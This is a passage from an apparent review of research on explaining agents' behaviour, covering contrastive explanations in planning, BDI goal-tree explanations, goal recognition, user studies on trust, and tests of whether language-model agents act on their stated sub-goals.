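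One can find such causes by abstraction, which means simplifying the problem by removing a detail. If the two plans cost the same once the weight limit is gone, then the weight limit explains the difference. Krarup, Coles and colleagues score an abstraction on two measures:

convergence = 1 − (gap between the plans after the change) / (gap before it)

perturbation = (change in the cost of the original plan) / (its original cost)

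An ideal abstraction has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, meaning that it closes the gap completely without affecting the original plan. Neither of the following abstractions does both. If we remove the 10 metres of a failed search, trying the near opening first comes to 53 metres and the far opening still takes 50. The gap shrinks from 10 to 3, so convergence is 0.7 and perturbation is 0. If we remove the risk of a dead end instead, the near opening takes 25 metres. The robot would now choose it without being told to, so the gap disappears and convergence is 1, which means the risk explains the whole difference. But removing the risk also changes the problem a good deal, because the best plan falls from 50 metres to 25, a perturbation of 0.5.

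In the study, 20 people recruited online each worked through four tasks, involving a delivery round, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover. For each task, they saw the best plan and then explained why two added constraints made the plan slower or the task impossible. Of the 160 explanations they gave, 123 (77%) were causal and 37 were descriptive.

The researchers could match 151 of the explanations (94%) to at least one abstraction. This was a loose standard, because almost any reason taken from the task counted. For instance, a descriptive answer about an extra journey counted as removing the time that the journey takes. The quality of the abstractions is more informative. Of the 265 they extracted, 159 (60%) closed the gap completely, and 127 of those also left the original plan's cost unchanged. Another 48 did not close it at all.

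Many of the irrelevant reasons came from the satellite task. One of its constraints forced the satellite to use a second instrument, and people blamed the time needed to switch it on and calibrate it. The satellite could do this while doing other things, so it added no time. Yet the paper's example of a causal answer also ends with calibration time as the reason. A causal answer in this study is therefore one that offers a reason, whether or not the reason is right. An explainer that imitated people would sometimes give plausible explanations that aren't faithful.

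The researchers had expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did. The rest combined two to five causes, and the test of the hypothesis was not significant (p = 0.26). The researchers still recommend that automatic explanations be minimal, though the data support this only weakly. The other tests treat all the answers as independent even though each person gave eight, so their p-values are probably too low.

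For the search robot, a descriptive answer would be "Trying the near opening first takes 60 metres instead of 50." Most people in the study went further than that, and their explanations were closer to a causal answer such as "The near opening is probably a dead end, and the way back from it is long." However, the participants were giving explanations rather than receiving them, and they knew all the rules of their tasks. A different experiment would be needed to test whether a listener would understand the robot better after the causal answer.

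### Choosing between goals of different kinds

The search robot measures all its options in metres, but many agents have to choose between goals that have no common unit. Explaining such a choice can require knowing which goal the agent puts first. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), an outline of a doctoral project, gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The proposed explanation is that the car meant both to change lanes and to stay safe, and put safety first when the two conflicted.

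Montese wants to infer such priorities from recorded behaviour. In her earlier work, the strength of an intention was the probability that the agent would fulfil a particular desire from its current state. This mixes up what the agent is trying to do with what its surroundings allow. Suppose a car has a 30% chance of completing a lane change. If no way of driving could raise that chance, the car is already doing all it can to change lanes. If different actions would raise it to 90%, the car is evidently not giving the lane change priority. Montese calls the highest attainable probability the potential intention, and comparing it with the actual probability distinguishes the two cases. Her work is still in progress, and she reports no test with users.

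*Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) uses the agent's own log instead. The agent moves each goal through four stages (active, pursuable, chosen and executive) and acts on it at the last. The user can ask why a goal is at one stage rather than another. The method reconstructs what the agent believed at that moment and looks for three kinds of reason: a missing belief that would have let the goal advance, a belief that prevented it from advancing, or a conflicting goal that the agent preferred.

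Their example resembles the robot that passes the nearest opening. A cleaning robot mops up a spill, ignores another spill in the next cell, and goes off to sweep up dry dirt further away. This is more puzzling because the robot ranks mopping the second spill above sweeping. But according to the log, the mop had broken by then and there was no replacement, so the preference did not affect its choice. If the mop had been working, the useful answer would have explained the robot's preferences, which Winikoff's agents can read off the goal tree.

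Jasinski and colleagues' method returns a set of relevant beliefs, not a finished explanation. They leave the choice among possible explanations to later work. They illustrate the method with the cleaning robot but do not test it on people.

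## An agent that answers from its tree of goals

Jasinski and colleagues explain why an agent selected one goal rather than another. Winikoff starts from a single action and works up through the goals it serves. His method gives preferences as well as beliefs and goals as reasons, and it shortens the answer when the user names the action they expected. He has also tried the explanations on people.

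### From a program to a tree

The programmer of a BDI agent writes a library of plans. In AgentSpeak, a well-known language for such agents, each plan consists of an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* uses the example of a household robot whose owner has asked for a beer. The request gives the robot the goal of getting its owner a beer, and several plans could serve that goal. If the robot is at the fridge and believes there is beer in it, it can take one out. If it believes there is none, it can order more. The robot checks which plans fit its current beliefs, commits to one and carries out the steps. Some steps are sub-goals, which trigger plans of their own.

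In the goal-plan tree for such a program, each action at the bottom has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can act, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. Some of the goals above require the agent to complete everything below them, in a fixed order or in any order. Others let the agent pick one of several options, and an option can have a condition that must be true before the agent can pick it.

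Winikoff's running example is the one that Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, used in 2021 to illustrate the method that he has now extended. Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen coffee is free but bad, the coffee in his colleague Ann's office is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive. Jo's tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (choose one option)
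  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one option)
      - Fetch his own card, if he has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Take a pod
    - Get the coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if he has money (in order)
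    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose Jo fetches his own card, goes to the kitchen and gets a coffee. He could have borrowed a colleague's card, and he had money for the shop, but Ann was out. If somebody asks why he fetched his card, the method collects three kinds of reason:

1. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The method skips any goal that merely offers options, because the chosen option is more informative. "Jo wanted kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "Jo wanted coffee".
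2. Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The preconditions of earlier actions count too, unless Jo's own previous steps had brought them about.
3. Valuings are preferences. The term comes from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their behaviour. If another option was open and Jo didn't take it, the method reports that he preferred the one he took.

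Together these give six reasons. If the questioner adds "instead of a colleague's card", the method finds the lowest goal that the two actions share, which here is getting a staff card. It removes the goals above both actions, along with their conditions and the choices Jo made higher up. It keeps the choice at the shared goal because the two actions branch there. This leaves two reasons.

The first two columns of answers below are Winikoff's. The third applies his definition to a different foil.

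| Reason for fetching the card | No contrast | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo wanted kitchen coffee. | Yes | No | Yes |
| He had his own card. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card was available. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office. | Yes | No | Yes |
| He preferred his own card to a colleague's. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Yes | No | Yes |

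The method removes what the two actions have in common. Fetching the card and going to the shop share only the goal at the top of the tree, so it removes none of the six reasons. But two of those reasons have nothing to do with the shop. Ann's absence ruled out her office, and Jo's preference for his own card only explains why he didn't borrow one. Lipton's test is stricter because it requires a reason to separate the fact from the foil.

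The sub-goal of getting kitchen coffee appears in the third column but not the second because the method names a sub-goal only when the foil falls outside it. Someone who expected Jo to borrow a card had already assumed the right sub-goal and doesn't need to be told it. Someone who expected him to head for the shop had assumed the wrong one, as the watcher on the stairs did, and in principle the explanation corrects that mistake.

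It does not state a sub-goal counterfactual, because Winikoff designed it for contrastive questions, not hypothetical ones. The tree still contains the answer to "What would Jo have done if he had been after shop coffee?", since the first step under shop coffee is to go to the shop. Winikoff leaves hypothetical questions to future work, and the ones he lists concern changes to the situation or the behaviour, not the sub-goal.

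The method infers valuings from the choice itself, so they can be wrong. If Jo's program had picked between the two cards at random, "he preferred his own card" would be false. Winikoff uses a separate type of node for options that the agent tries in a fixed order, and the method reports no preference among them. Suppose Jo always tries the office first, the kitchen second and the shop third, and ends up at the shop. If asked why he went there instead of to the kitchen, he would say that he wanted shop coffee, he had money and no staff card was available, but not that he preferred the shop. The explanation is faithful only if the programmer has given each node the right type.

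Even a genuine preference explains little if the agent gives no reason for it. The 2021 version labelled each option with its quality, cost and distance, so an agent could explain that it chose worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that one could add these labels to the new method.

### Questions without a foil

People often ask "why did you do that?" without saying what alternative they have in mind. In that case, the method finds every valid alternative, or foil, works out the contrastive answer for each, and keeps every reason that appears in at least one answer.

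A valid foil is, roughly, something the agent could have done instead of the action. Checking this directly would mean exploring every way the day could have gone, so Winikoff uses a shortcut. He goes up the tree from the action to each goal that offers options, and lists the first actions of the options the agent didn't take. The action in question must also be a possible first step of its own option. Jo's card has three valid foils: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Going to the office counts even though Ann was out, because the shortcut doesn't depend on whether an option's condition held. That seems right, since the person asking may not know she was out.

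In this example, the procedure does not shorten the answer to an open question about the card, because the shop alone brings back all six reasons.

The definition gives an empty answer to open questions about later steps. For example, going to the kitchen is never the first step of getting kitchen coffee, so it has no valid foil. When the user does name a foil, Winikoff makes a related assumption, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, that people ask about the first action that surprised them and accept everything before it. But somebody who meets Jo in the corridor never saw him fetch the card, so they would have to ask why he was going to the kitchen instead of the shop.

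Davies and Esfandiari avoid the difficulty by requiring a foil. Their software finds the plan the agent followed and the most similar plan that would have produced the foil. It then lists the conditions that only the second plan needed, and searches the agent's log for the last event that made each one false. If the household robot orders beer instead of taking one from the fridge, both methods give the same reason, that the fridge had no beer. Davies and Esfandiari's software also reports when the robot found this out.

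However, their method has no equivalent of valuings, so it can't explain a choice between two plans that were both possible. It can also give a reason too close to the action to be useful. In one of their three test programs, a car turns left instead of right, and the explanation is that its chosen route did not go right. The useful reason is a traffic report earlier in the log. Davies and Esfandiari did not test their explanations on people.

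### How much shorter the answers become

A contrastive answer from Winikoff's method is never longer than the full one, because naming a foil only removes reasons. To find out how much shorter it usually is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and every goal had between two and five children. He based these limits on a tree for making pancakes that Joost Broekens and colleagues published in 2010.

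For every action in every tree, his program generated a run in which the agent performed that action. It then counted the reasons in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, so longer explanations were shortened more. He also found that contrastive explanations were much shorter for two ready-made trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

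The test measures length well, but it covers only questions that name a foil. Jo's card shows that the explanation may be no shorter when the user doesn't name one. Counting reasons also can't show whether the remaining ones are those the user needed.

### Earlier experiments with BDI explanations

Researchers had been asking people about explanations of this kind for more than a decade. Maaike Harbers, whose 2011 dissertation was about virtual training, used fixed patterns, such as a goal and the belief that made the action possible, to extract reasons from goal trees. Broekens and colleagues, and later Frank Kaptein and colleagues, compared kinds of explanation and found that the results depended on the action being explained. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) write in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that much of this work limited an explanation to a single goal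 or belief.

Winikoff and colleagues had 109 people rank five explanations of why Jo got his coffee where he did. The two ranked highest both included his preferences. One also gave a belief, and the other compared the coffee he chose with the alternatives. Harbers's combination of goal and belief ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room") ranked below them. This isn't much evidence against naming sub-goals, because Jo would have wanted coffee wherever he went. The sub-goal that distinguished his choice was to get office coffee.

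Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to rank explanations for a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket home. Including a preference in an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. The explanation people liked most combined preferences with beliefs, and it was longer than two of its rivals. They concluded that explanations with a single reason are too short.

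These rankings show what people like to read, which may not be what helps them. In a 2021 driving experiment by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding significantly more than ordinary ones did, but they did help them judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In 2019, Kaptein and colleagues tested a health app for children with diabetes and found that explanations made users less likely to follow its recommendations.

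### Pancakes and a rescue drone

For his own experiment, Winikoff recruited adults online and assigned them at random to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three short situations about a robot making pancakes, then three about a search-and-rescue drone. His software generated the reasons from goal-plan trees, and he put them into English by hand.

After each situation, participants rated their trust in the agent and said whether it had done what it should. After the third situation, they also rated six statements about the agent, such as that it was predictable or that they were wary of it. The average of these six ratings was the main measure of trust. At the end, all participants saw the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations and chose between them.

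| What the agent did | Reasons in the full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients were at home. | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | 3 | It had no mixer. | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It had a spatula. | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the charging station. | Full |
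| Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 | It was with the rescuer and holding the supplies, which it had not yet delivered. | None that was significant |
| Flew towards the depot | 7 | It was not holding the supplies and was not at the depot. | Split between the two |

Every full explanation included a goal, but no contrastive one did, because the method removed the goals, which were all above both the action and the foil in the tree. The experiment therefore did not test whether naming a sub-goal helps, and no explanation covered what the agent would have done under another sub-goal. Only the fourth and fifth contrastive explanations mentioned the foil. In the other four, participants saw a short list of reasons with no sign that it was contrastive. A group given equally short explanations chosen another way would have shown whether the contrast mattered or only the length.

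Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104. Thirty participants had failed at least one of two attention checks, and he excluded another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent. These are the median trust scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has alternatives because one passage in the paper gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another gives them the other way round. Winikoff's version in the conference proceedings has the same discrepancy. Full explanations have the lowest median in either case, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

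Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation. The experiment is therefore evidence that contrastive explanations are better than full ones, but not that explanations increase trust. It could have missed a small benefit, since the reported averages imply only about 35 people per group. People also differed a good deal beforehand in their general trust in technology, which correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

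People given contrastive explanations were also more confident than those given full ones that the robot had acted correctly in the first two situations (p = 0.005 and p = 0.040). The evidence that contrastive explanations improved understanding is weaker. Participants rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what either agent would do next. The contrastive group's ratings were significantly higher in only one of six situations (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance.

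In the third and fourth situations, people who received full explanations were less sure that the agent had acted correctly than people who received none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). In the same two situations, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but the difference in trust was not significant.

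### Why the full explanations did worse

Winikoff speculates that explanations that are too long or too complex lower trust and confidence, but his data give this little support. The two full explanations that significantly lowered confidence had four reasons each, while those with five or seven reasons had no such effect. Participants who received full explanations were also not significantly more likely to rate the amount of detail as excessive. In the bus-ticket survey, too, respondents did not like the shortest explanations best.

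The content of the full explanations may have mattered more than their length. In the last two situations, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentions a task to guide the rescuer. The contrastive explanation leaves this task out. So people in the full group read a sub-goal that didn't match the request, which may have reduced their trust in the drone.

Another weakness of the comparison with no explanation is that the descriptions of the situations often already contained the reason. For example, everyone read that the robot had no mixer, and some then read that it mixed by hand because it had no mixer. An explanation that repeats what people know can hardly improve their understanding, and Kaptein and colleagues had suggested that such repetition might have put off the users of their health app. A fairer test would use an agent whose sub-goal the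 person watching doesn't know.

The 27 exclusions are also a concern. Winikoff put each person's answer to the single question about trust and their ratings of the six statements on a scale of ten, and excluded anyone whose two scores differed by two or more. This removed about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, using a criterion based on the outcome he was measuring. A participant could trust the robot in general and still disagree with the statement that it would be "correct all the time". The remaining groups are almost equal in size, so the exclusions probably did not fall mainly on one of them. But Winikoff does not report the results with these people included, and including them might change the result for the drone, which is close to the threshold.

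Higher trust in this experiment does not mean better-calibrated trust either. Winikoff regards both agents as trustworthy, and participants never saw one make a clear mistake. Participants also had no decision to make, so the experiment did not measure reliance. The situations were a few lines of text about familiar tasks, and Winikoff recommends testing other systems and scenarios.

His account of the preferences is more convincing than his account of length. A contrastive explanation is useful only if its foil is the alternative the listener had in mind. When the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula, the foil was tossing it. Having a spatula is a good reason not to toss it. But a participant might have wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all just then. The answer was that the first side was ready, but the method had removed this reason because it would have applied equally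 to a toss.

The drone that flew to the charging station is an even clearer case. It had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low. The natural foil is going to the rescuer, which belongs to a different sub-goal. The contrastive explanation instead compared flying to the charger with charging, and the reason it gave was that the drone wasn't there yet. It left out the low battery because that was a reason for both actions. Participants preferred the full explanation more strongly here than in any other situation, although it always came first on the page, which may have helped it slightly.

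Winikoff's remedy is to let users name the foil themselves. If someone asked why the drone had flown to the charger instead of guiding the rescuer, the low battery should reappear in the answer, because it is a reason to fly to the charger but not to guide the rescuer. The user would still have to express the foil as one of the drone's actions, and Davies and Esfandiari point out that people may not know which actions it can take.

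## An agent whose sub-goal has to be inferred from outside

Winikoff's agents take the reasons for their actions from a goal tree that a programmer wrote. An observer has no such tree for a ship on a coast guard's screen, or for a game-playing program that learned a single policy by trial and error. The observer must guess the agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Anyone who then explains the behaviour by that goal must also justify the guess.

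Researchers call this kind of inference goal recognition. Most experiments on it concern overall goals, but the methods only need a list of candidates, which could be sub-goals.

### How a move counts for one goal against another

A goal recogniser is a program that uses an agent's moves to assign a probability to each candidate goal. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to explain its output. The paper's recogniser uses a planner, software that finds the shortest route to a goal. After each move, it plans a route from the agent's current position to each candidate goal and adds the number of moves already made. If the total is no longer than the shortest route from the start, the moves fit that goal perfectly. The longer the detour, the lower the goal's probability.

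Weight of evidence, a measure from statistics, turns these probabilities into a comparison between two goals, g and g′:

weight = log [P(g | moves so far) / P(g′ | moves so far)]

A weight of zero means the moves fit both goals equally well, and a positive weight favours g. The formula assumes the goals were equally likely at the start.

In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid of 45 numbered cells towards one of three goals. Its first few moves fit all three. It then moves right from cell 23 to cell 26 and up to cell 17, and the recogniser selects g2. After the first step to the right, g2 has a probability of 0.36 and g1 has 0.27, which gives a weight of about 0.28. The last column below shows the difference between successive weights.

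| Move | Weight for g2 over g1 | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 23 to 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Right, 24 to 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Right, 25 to 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Up, 26 to 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

To answer "why g2?", the method picks the move with the highest weight, which is the step up to cell 17. To answer "why not g1?", it picks the move with the lowest weight, which is the step right from cell 23 to cell 24, where the agent first turned away from g1. It then plans a route from cell 23 to g1 and reports the first move of that route. The answer is that the agent moved right from 23, but would have moved up to 14 if its goal had been g1. For g3, the move with the lowest weight is the step up from cell 26, where the agent would have gone right to 27 if its goal had been g3.

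The rule for "why" questions has a flaw. The weights are running totals, so as long as the evidence keeps growing, the latest move always has the highest weight. The step up to cell 17 is a good reason for choosing g2 over g3, because no earlier move separated the two. But the last column shows that it did less than any other move to separate g2 from g1.

The answer to "why not g1?" has the form of a sub-goal counterfactual. For the taxi, one could rerun the agent's own policy with a different sub-goal. Here nobody can run the agent's policy, so we have to use the planner instead, and the claim is about what an efficient agent would have done at cell 23. A clumsy agent heading for g1 might have turned right too. The alternative move doesn't always rule out the predicted goal either. As Alshehri and colleagues point out, going right to cell 27 would also have been the start of a longer route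 to g2.

The method does not explain why the agent had one goal rather than another. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes an attempt to do so. A model inferred an agent's beliefs and desires from the first half of its path. The experimenters then edited one belief or desire and compared the goal the model now predicted with the goal a simulated agent chose when given the same edit. The simulated agent's goal was among the model's top five predictions in 33–47% of cases, well above chance, but exact agreement was limited.

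### Box-pushing and suspicious ships

Alshehri and colleagues based their method on how people explain such guesses. They showed 36 people clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage places, and asked which place the player was heading for and why. People often pointed to a single telling move. When asked why they had ruled out another goal, some gave a counterfactual, for example that the player would have taken different steps to reach it.

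Three graduate students then marked the most important moves in 15 clips. The method's choices fully matched theirs on 14 clips for "why not" questions and 11 for "why" questions, and its counterfactual moves fully matched theirs on 11. Where the two differed on "why" questions, the students tended to name the same move for both questions. In the case the paper analyses, they picked an early move and the method picked the last one, which would be expected if the running totals favour late moves. The researchers suspect that the students confused the two questions. All three students preferred the method's answers after seeing both versions.

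In a second study, 65 people saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal, and about half also received explanations. Those with explanations predicted better (p = 0.03). They also rated the recogniser as significantly more reliable and safe, but not significantly more predictable.

The third study is the most useful because it separates the counterfactual from the rest of the explanation. In it, 280 participants judged which of three ports a ship was heading for and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked unaided and another saw only the recogniser's prediction. A third group also saw the telling moves, and a fourth saw the telling moves and the counterfactual. The table covers the port judgements and the ratings.

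| Measure | Effect of adding the telling moves to the prediction | Effect of then adding the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong predictions | More often (p = 0.02) | Less often (p = 0.03) |
| Rejecting right predictions | No significant change | Less often (p < 0.001) |
| Trust in the recogniser | No significant change | Higher on three of four ratings |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | Not applicable | No significant change |

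This is nearly the reverse of Gajcin and Dusparic's result with car crashes, where the full counterfactual made people more confident but no better at the task. Here the explanation improved people's decisions without making them more satisfied. Trust rose while reliance became more appropriate, as one would hope if trust were becoming better calibrated, though this was trust in the recogniser rather than in the ship.

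The benefit is smaller than it appears in the table. People who saw only the prediction judged the port less accurately than people who worked unaided (p = 0.002). The complete explanation made up for this, but its advantage over working unaided was not significant (p = 0.1). The researchers do not report that people who saw the complete explanation accepted wrong predictions less often than people who saw only the prediction, so the counterfactual may only have undone the harm caused by the telling moves. Both groups that saw explanations also took longer.

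The four groups did equally well at deciding whether to send the coast guard (p = 0.98). This decision also depended on whether the ship had entered a prohibited area, avoided surveillance or switched off its signal. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that people had too much to take in, but did not test this.

### A warning that people ignored

A recogniser's explanation could also point out where the prediction fits the evidence badly. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary rovers that collect rock and soil samples for one of several missions. An Impact explanation lists the most likely missions and the moves that raised their probability most. A Critique explanation adds a check against the rules of the task, using a planner to find which mission requirements each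 move has met or made easier to meet, and reports any moves that don't help with the predicted missions.

In one scenario, the recogniser favours missions 2 and 6 after ten moves. The Impact explanation gives their probabilities (23.7% and 22.5%) and the main reason, an early drive to waypoint 2. The Critique explanation adds that a rover has just gone to waypoint 3, which is useful only for soil samples that neither mission requires, and that every move so far would fit missions 1 and 4.

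The researchers analysed responses from 141 people. Each worked through one scenario in which the recogniser was right about both missions, one in which it was right about one of them, and one in which it was wrong about both. They rated the likelihood of each mission from 1 to 7 before and after the explanation. These are the average ratings of the correct missions by people who saw only Critique explanations:

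| Recogniser's prediction | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Half right | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 |

Impact explanations had no significant effect on any measure of accuracy. Critique explanations helped when the recogniser was at least partly right, but not when it was wrong, which is when people most needed the warning. When the prediction was right, the critique added only one sentence, confirming that all the moves fitted the prediction. So people seem to have taken in the confirmation but not the objections. Yet those who saw both kinds side by side rated critiques higher on five of six qualities, including how much they helped in judging when to trust the AI.

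The ship study is more encouraging because its counterfactual reduced the acceptance of wrong predictions compared with the telling moves alone. That counterfactual names the move the agent would have made under another goal, while a critique reports only a poor fit. A named move may be easier to act on, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show this. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues also suspect that their critiques were too mild or that their paid participants were not engaged enough.

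### Explanations that leave the goal out

Many explanations of learned agents don't mention a goal. They describe the next action, for example, or highlight the parts of the screen that influenced it. If people could work out the goal from these explanations, there would be less need to name it. Gyevnar and Towers had proposed testing whether they can, and Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

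Researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and then ghosts, a third to survive, and a fourth to lose a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals it was pursuing. All four agents were shown in the same 20 moments, so participants couldn't identify the goal from the picture of the game alone. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

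| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

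The last two columns combine the answers "confident" and "very confident". People beat chance for all four goals only with the video. With the reward forecasts, they did well for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), because that agent was the only one that predicted negative rewards, but they were close to chance for the others. With the highlighted pictures, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People may have seen a highlighted ghost, for example, and inferred a different goal from the one that made the ghost matter to the network.

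People couldn't tell which explanations had helped them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the descriptions of the next action, although they were right almost twice as often with the videos. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

So naming the goal gives people information that they mostly fail to infer from an account of the next action. The results suggest that showing a longer stretch of behaviour can partly make up for leaving the goal out, though even then people were wrong nearly half the time. The study didn't test any explanation that named the goal, so it doesn't show how much naming it would help with other tasks. Towers and colleagues mention other weaknesses: some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the survey had no attention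 checks, and the agents sometimes pursued their goals badly.

### A language model that questions a simulator

When several agents react to one another, it is harder to say what caused a move. A car may change lanes because of its own route or because another car is about to cut in. One can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time in a simulator. The difficulty is deciding what to change, and Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, leave that decision to a language model. Their system, AXIS, works in a loop:

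1. A user asks a question, such as why vehicle 0 changed lanes. AXIS gives the language model a written account of the scene, with the vehicles' movements summed up in phrases such as "slow down" or "change lane".
2. The language model chooses a query for the simulator.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns what the vehicles did, along with measures such as journey time.
4. The language model writes an explanation based on the result. It then asks another query or stops, with a limit of ten rounds.
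5. At the end, it combines everything it has learned into a final explanation.

It can use four kinds of query.

| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Remove | Takes a vehicle out of the scene |
| What if | Makes a vehicle do something else from a chosen moment |
| Add | Puts in a new vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

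One language model explained the lane change using two world counterfactuals, one in which vehicle 1 was absent and one in which vehicle 1 did not cut in. Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane in both, so the model concluded that it had moved over to avoid vehicle 1. None of the queries gives an existing vehicle a different goal. The simulator could probably support such a query, since "add" already lets the language model choose a new vehicle's goal.

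Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Another language model rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an explanation by experts, then used the explanation to choose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. In the table, the number before each arrow is for one of the five models without the simulator, and the number after it is for the same model with AXIS.

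| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without any explanation, the evaluator predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. Explanations written without the simulator therefore at best barely improved goal prediction, and often made it worse. AXIS improved goal prediction for four of the five language models, but action prediction fell for three of them. The standard errors are around ten percentage points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

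The gains in correctness are harder to interpret because AXIS had several attempts at each question and the baseline had one. For each question, the researchers report the AXIS explanation from the round that the evaluator scored highest for correctness and user preference combined. This selection would raise AXIS's correctness scores even if the simulations had been useless. Later rounds could also make an explanation worse. For example, Llama 70B sometimes removed an irrelevant vehicle and then based its whole explanation on the result. The researchers plan a study with people, partly because the evaluator marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that a person might not want.

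### Whether a language model pursues the sub-goal it states

An agent built on a language model will state its sub-goal if asked, and many such agents write out a plan before they act. But the statement is more text from the same model, and the agent may do something else, so the statement may not be a substitute for a goal recogniser. An experimenter can test it much as one would replay the taxi's decision, by changing the stated sub-goal instead of the sub-goal input. The experimenter stops the agent after it has stated its sub-goal, replaces the statement with a different one and lets the agent carry on. If the agent now acts on the new sub-goal, the statement was helping to produce its behaviour. If nothing changes, something else was probably directing the agent. *Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version of this test, in which the experimenter replaces one step of the agent's reasoning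 with a contradictory one, has the agent rewrite all the later steps and compares the final answers.

An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) illustrates why rewriting the later steps matters. Two small language models had to decide whether to move a file that might be locked. When the experimenters inserted reasoning written for the opposite case, the models mostly acted on it. When they kept the reasoning and changed the recorded facts instead, the decision changed in at most two of more than a hundred pairs of cases. Editing only the sentences about the lock, while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place, changed just one decision. Someone who replaced only the sentence that names a sub-goal could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent's stated reasoning has no influence.

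Experimenters also need to rule out effects of the added text that don't come from its meaning. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares an agent's internal states with and without its plan in the record, and acknowledges that the two records also differ in length and structure. It recommends controls such as filler text of the same length and plans with their steps shuffled.

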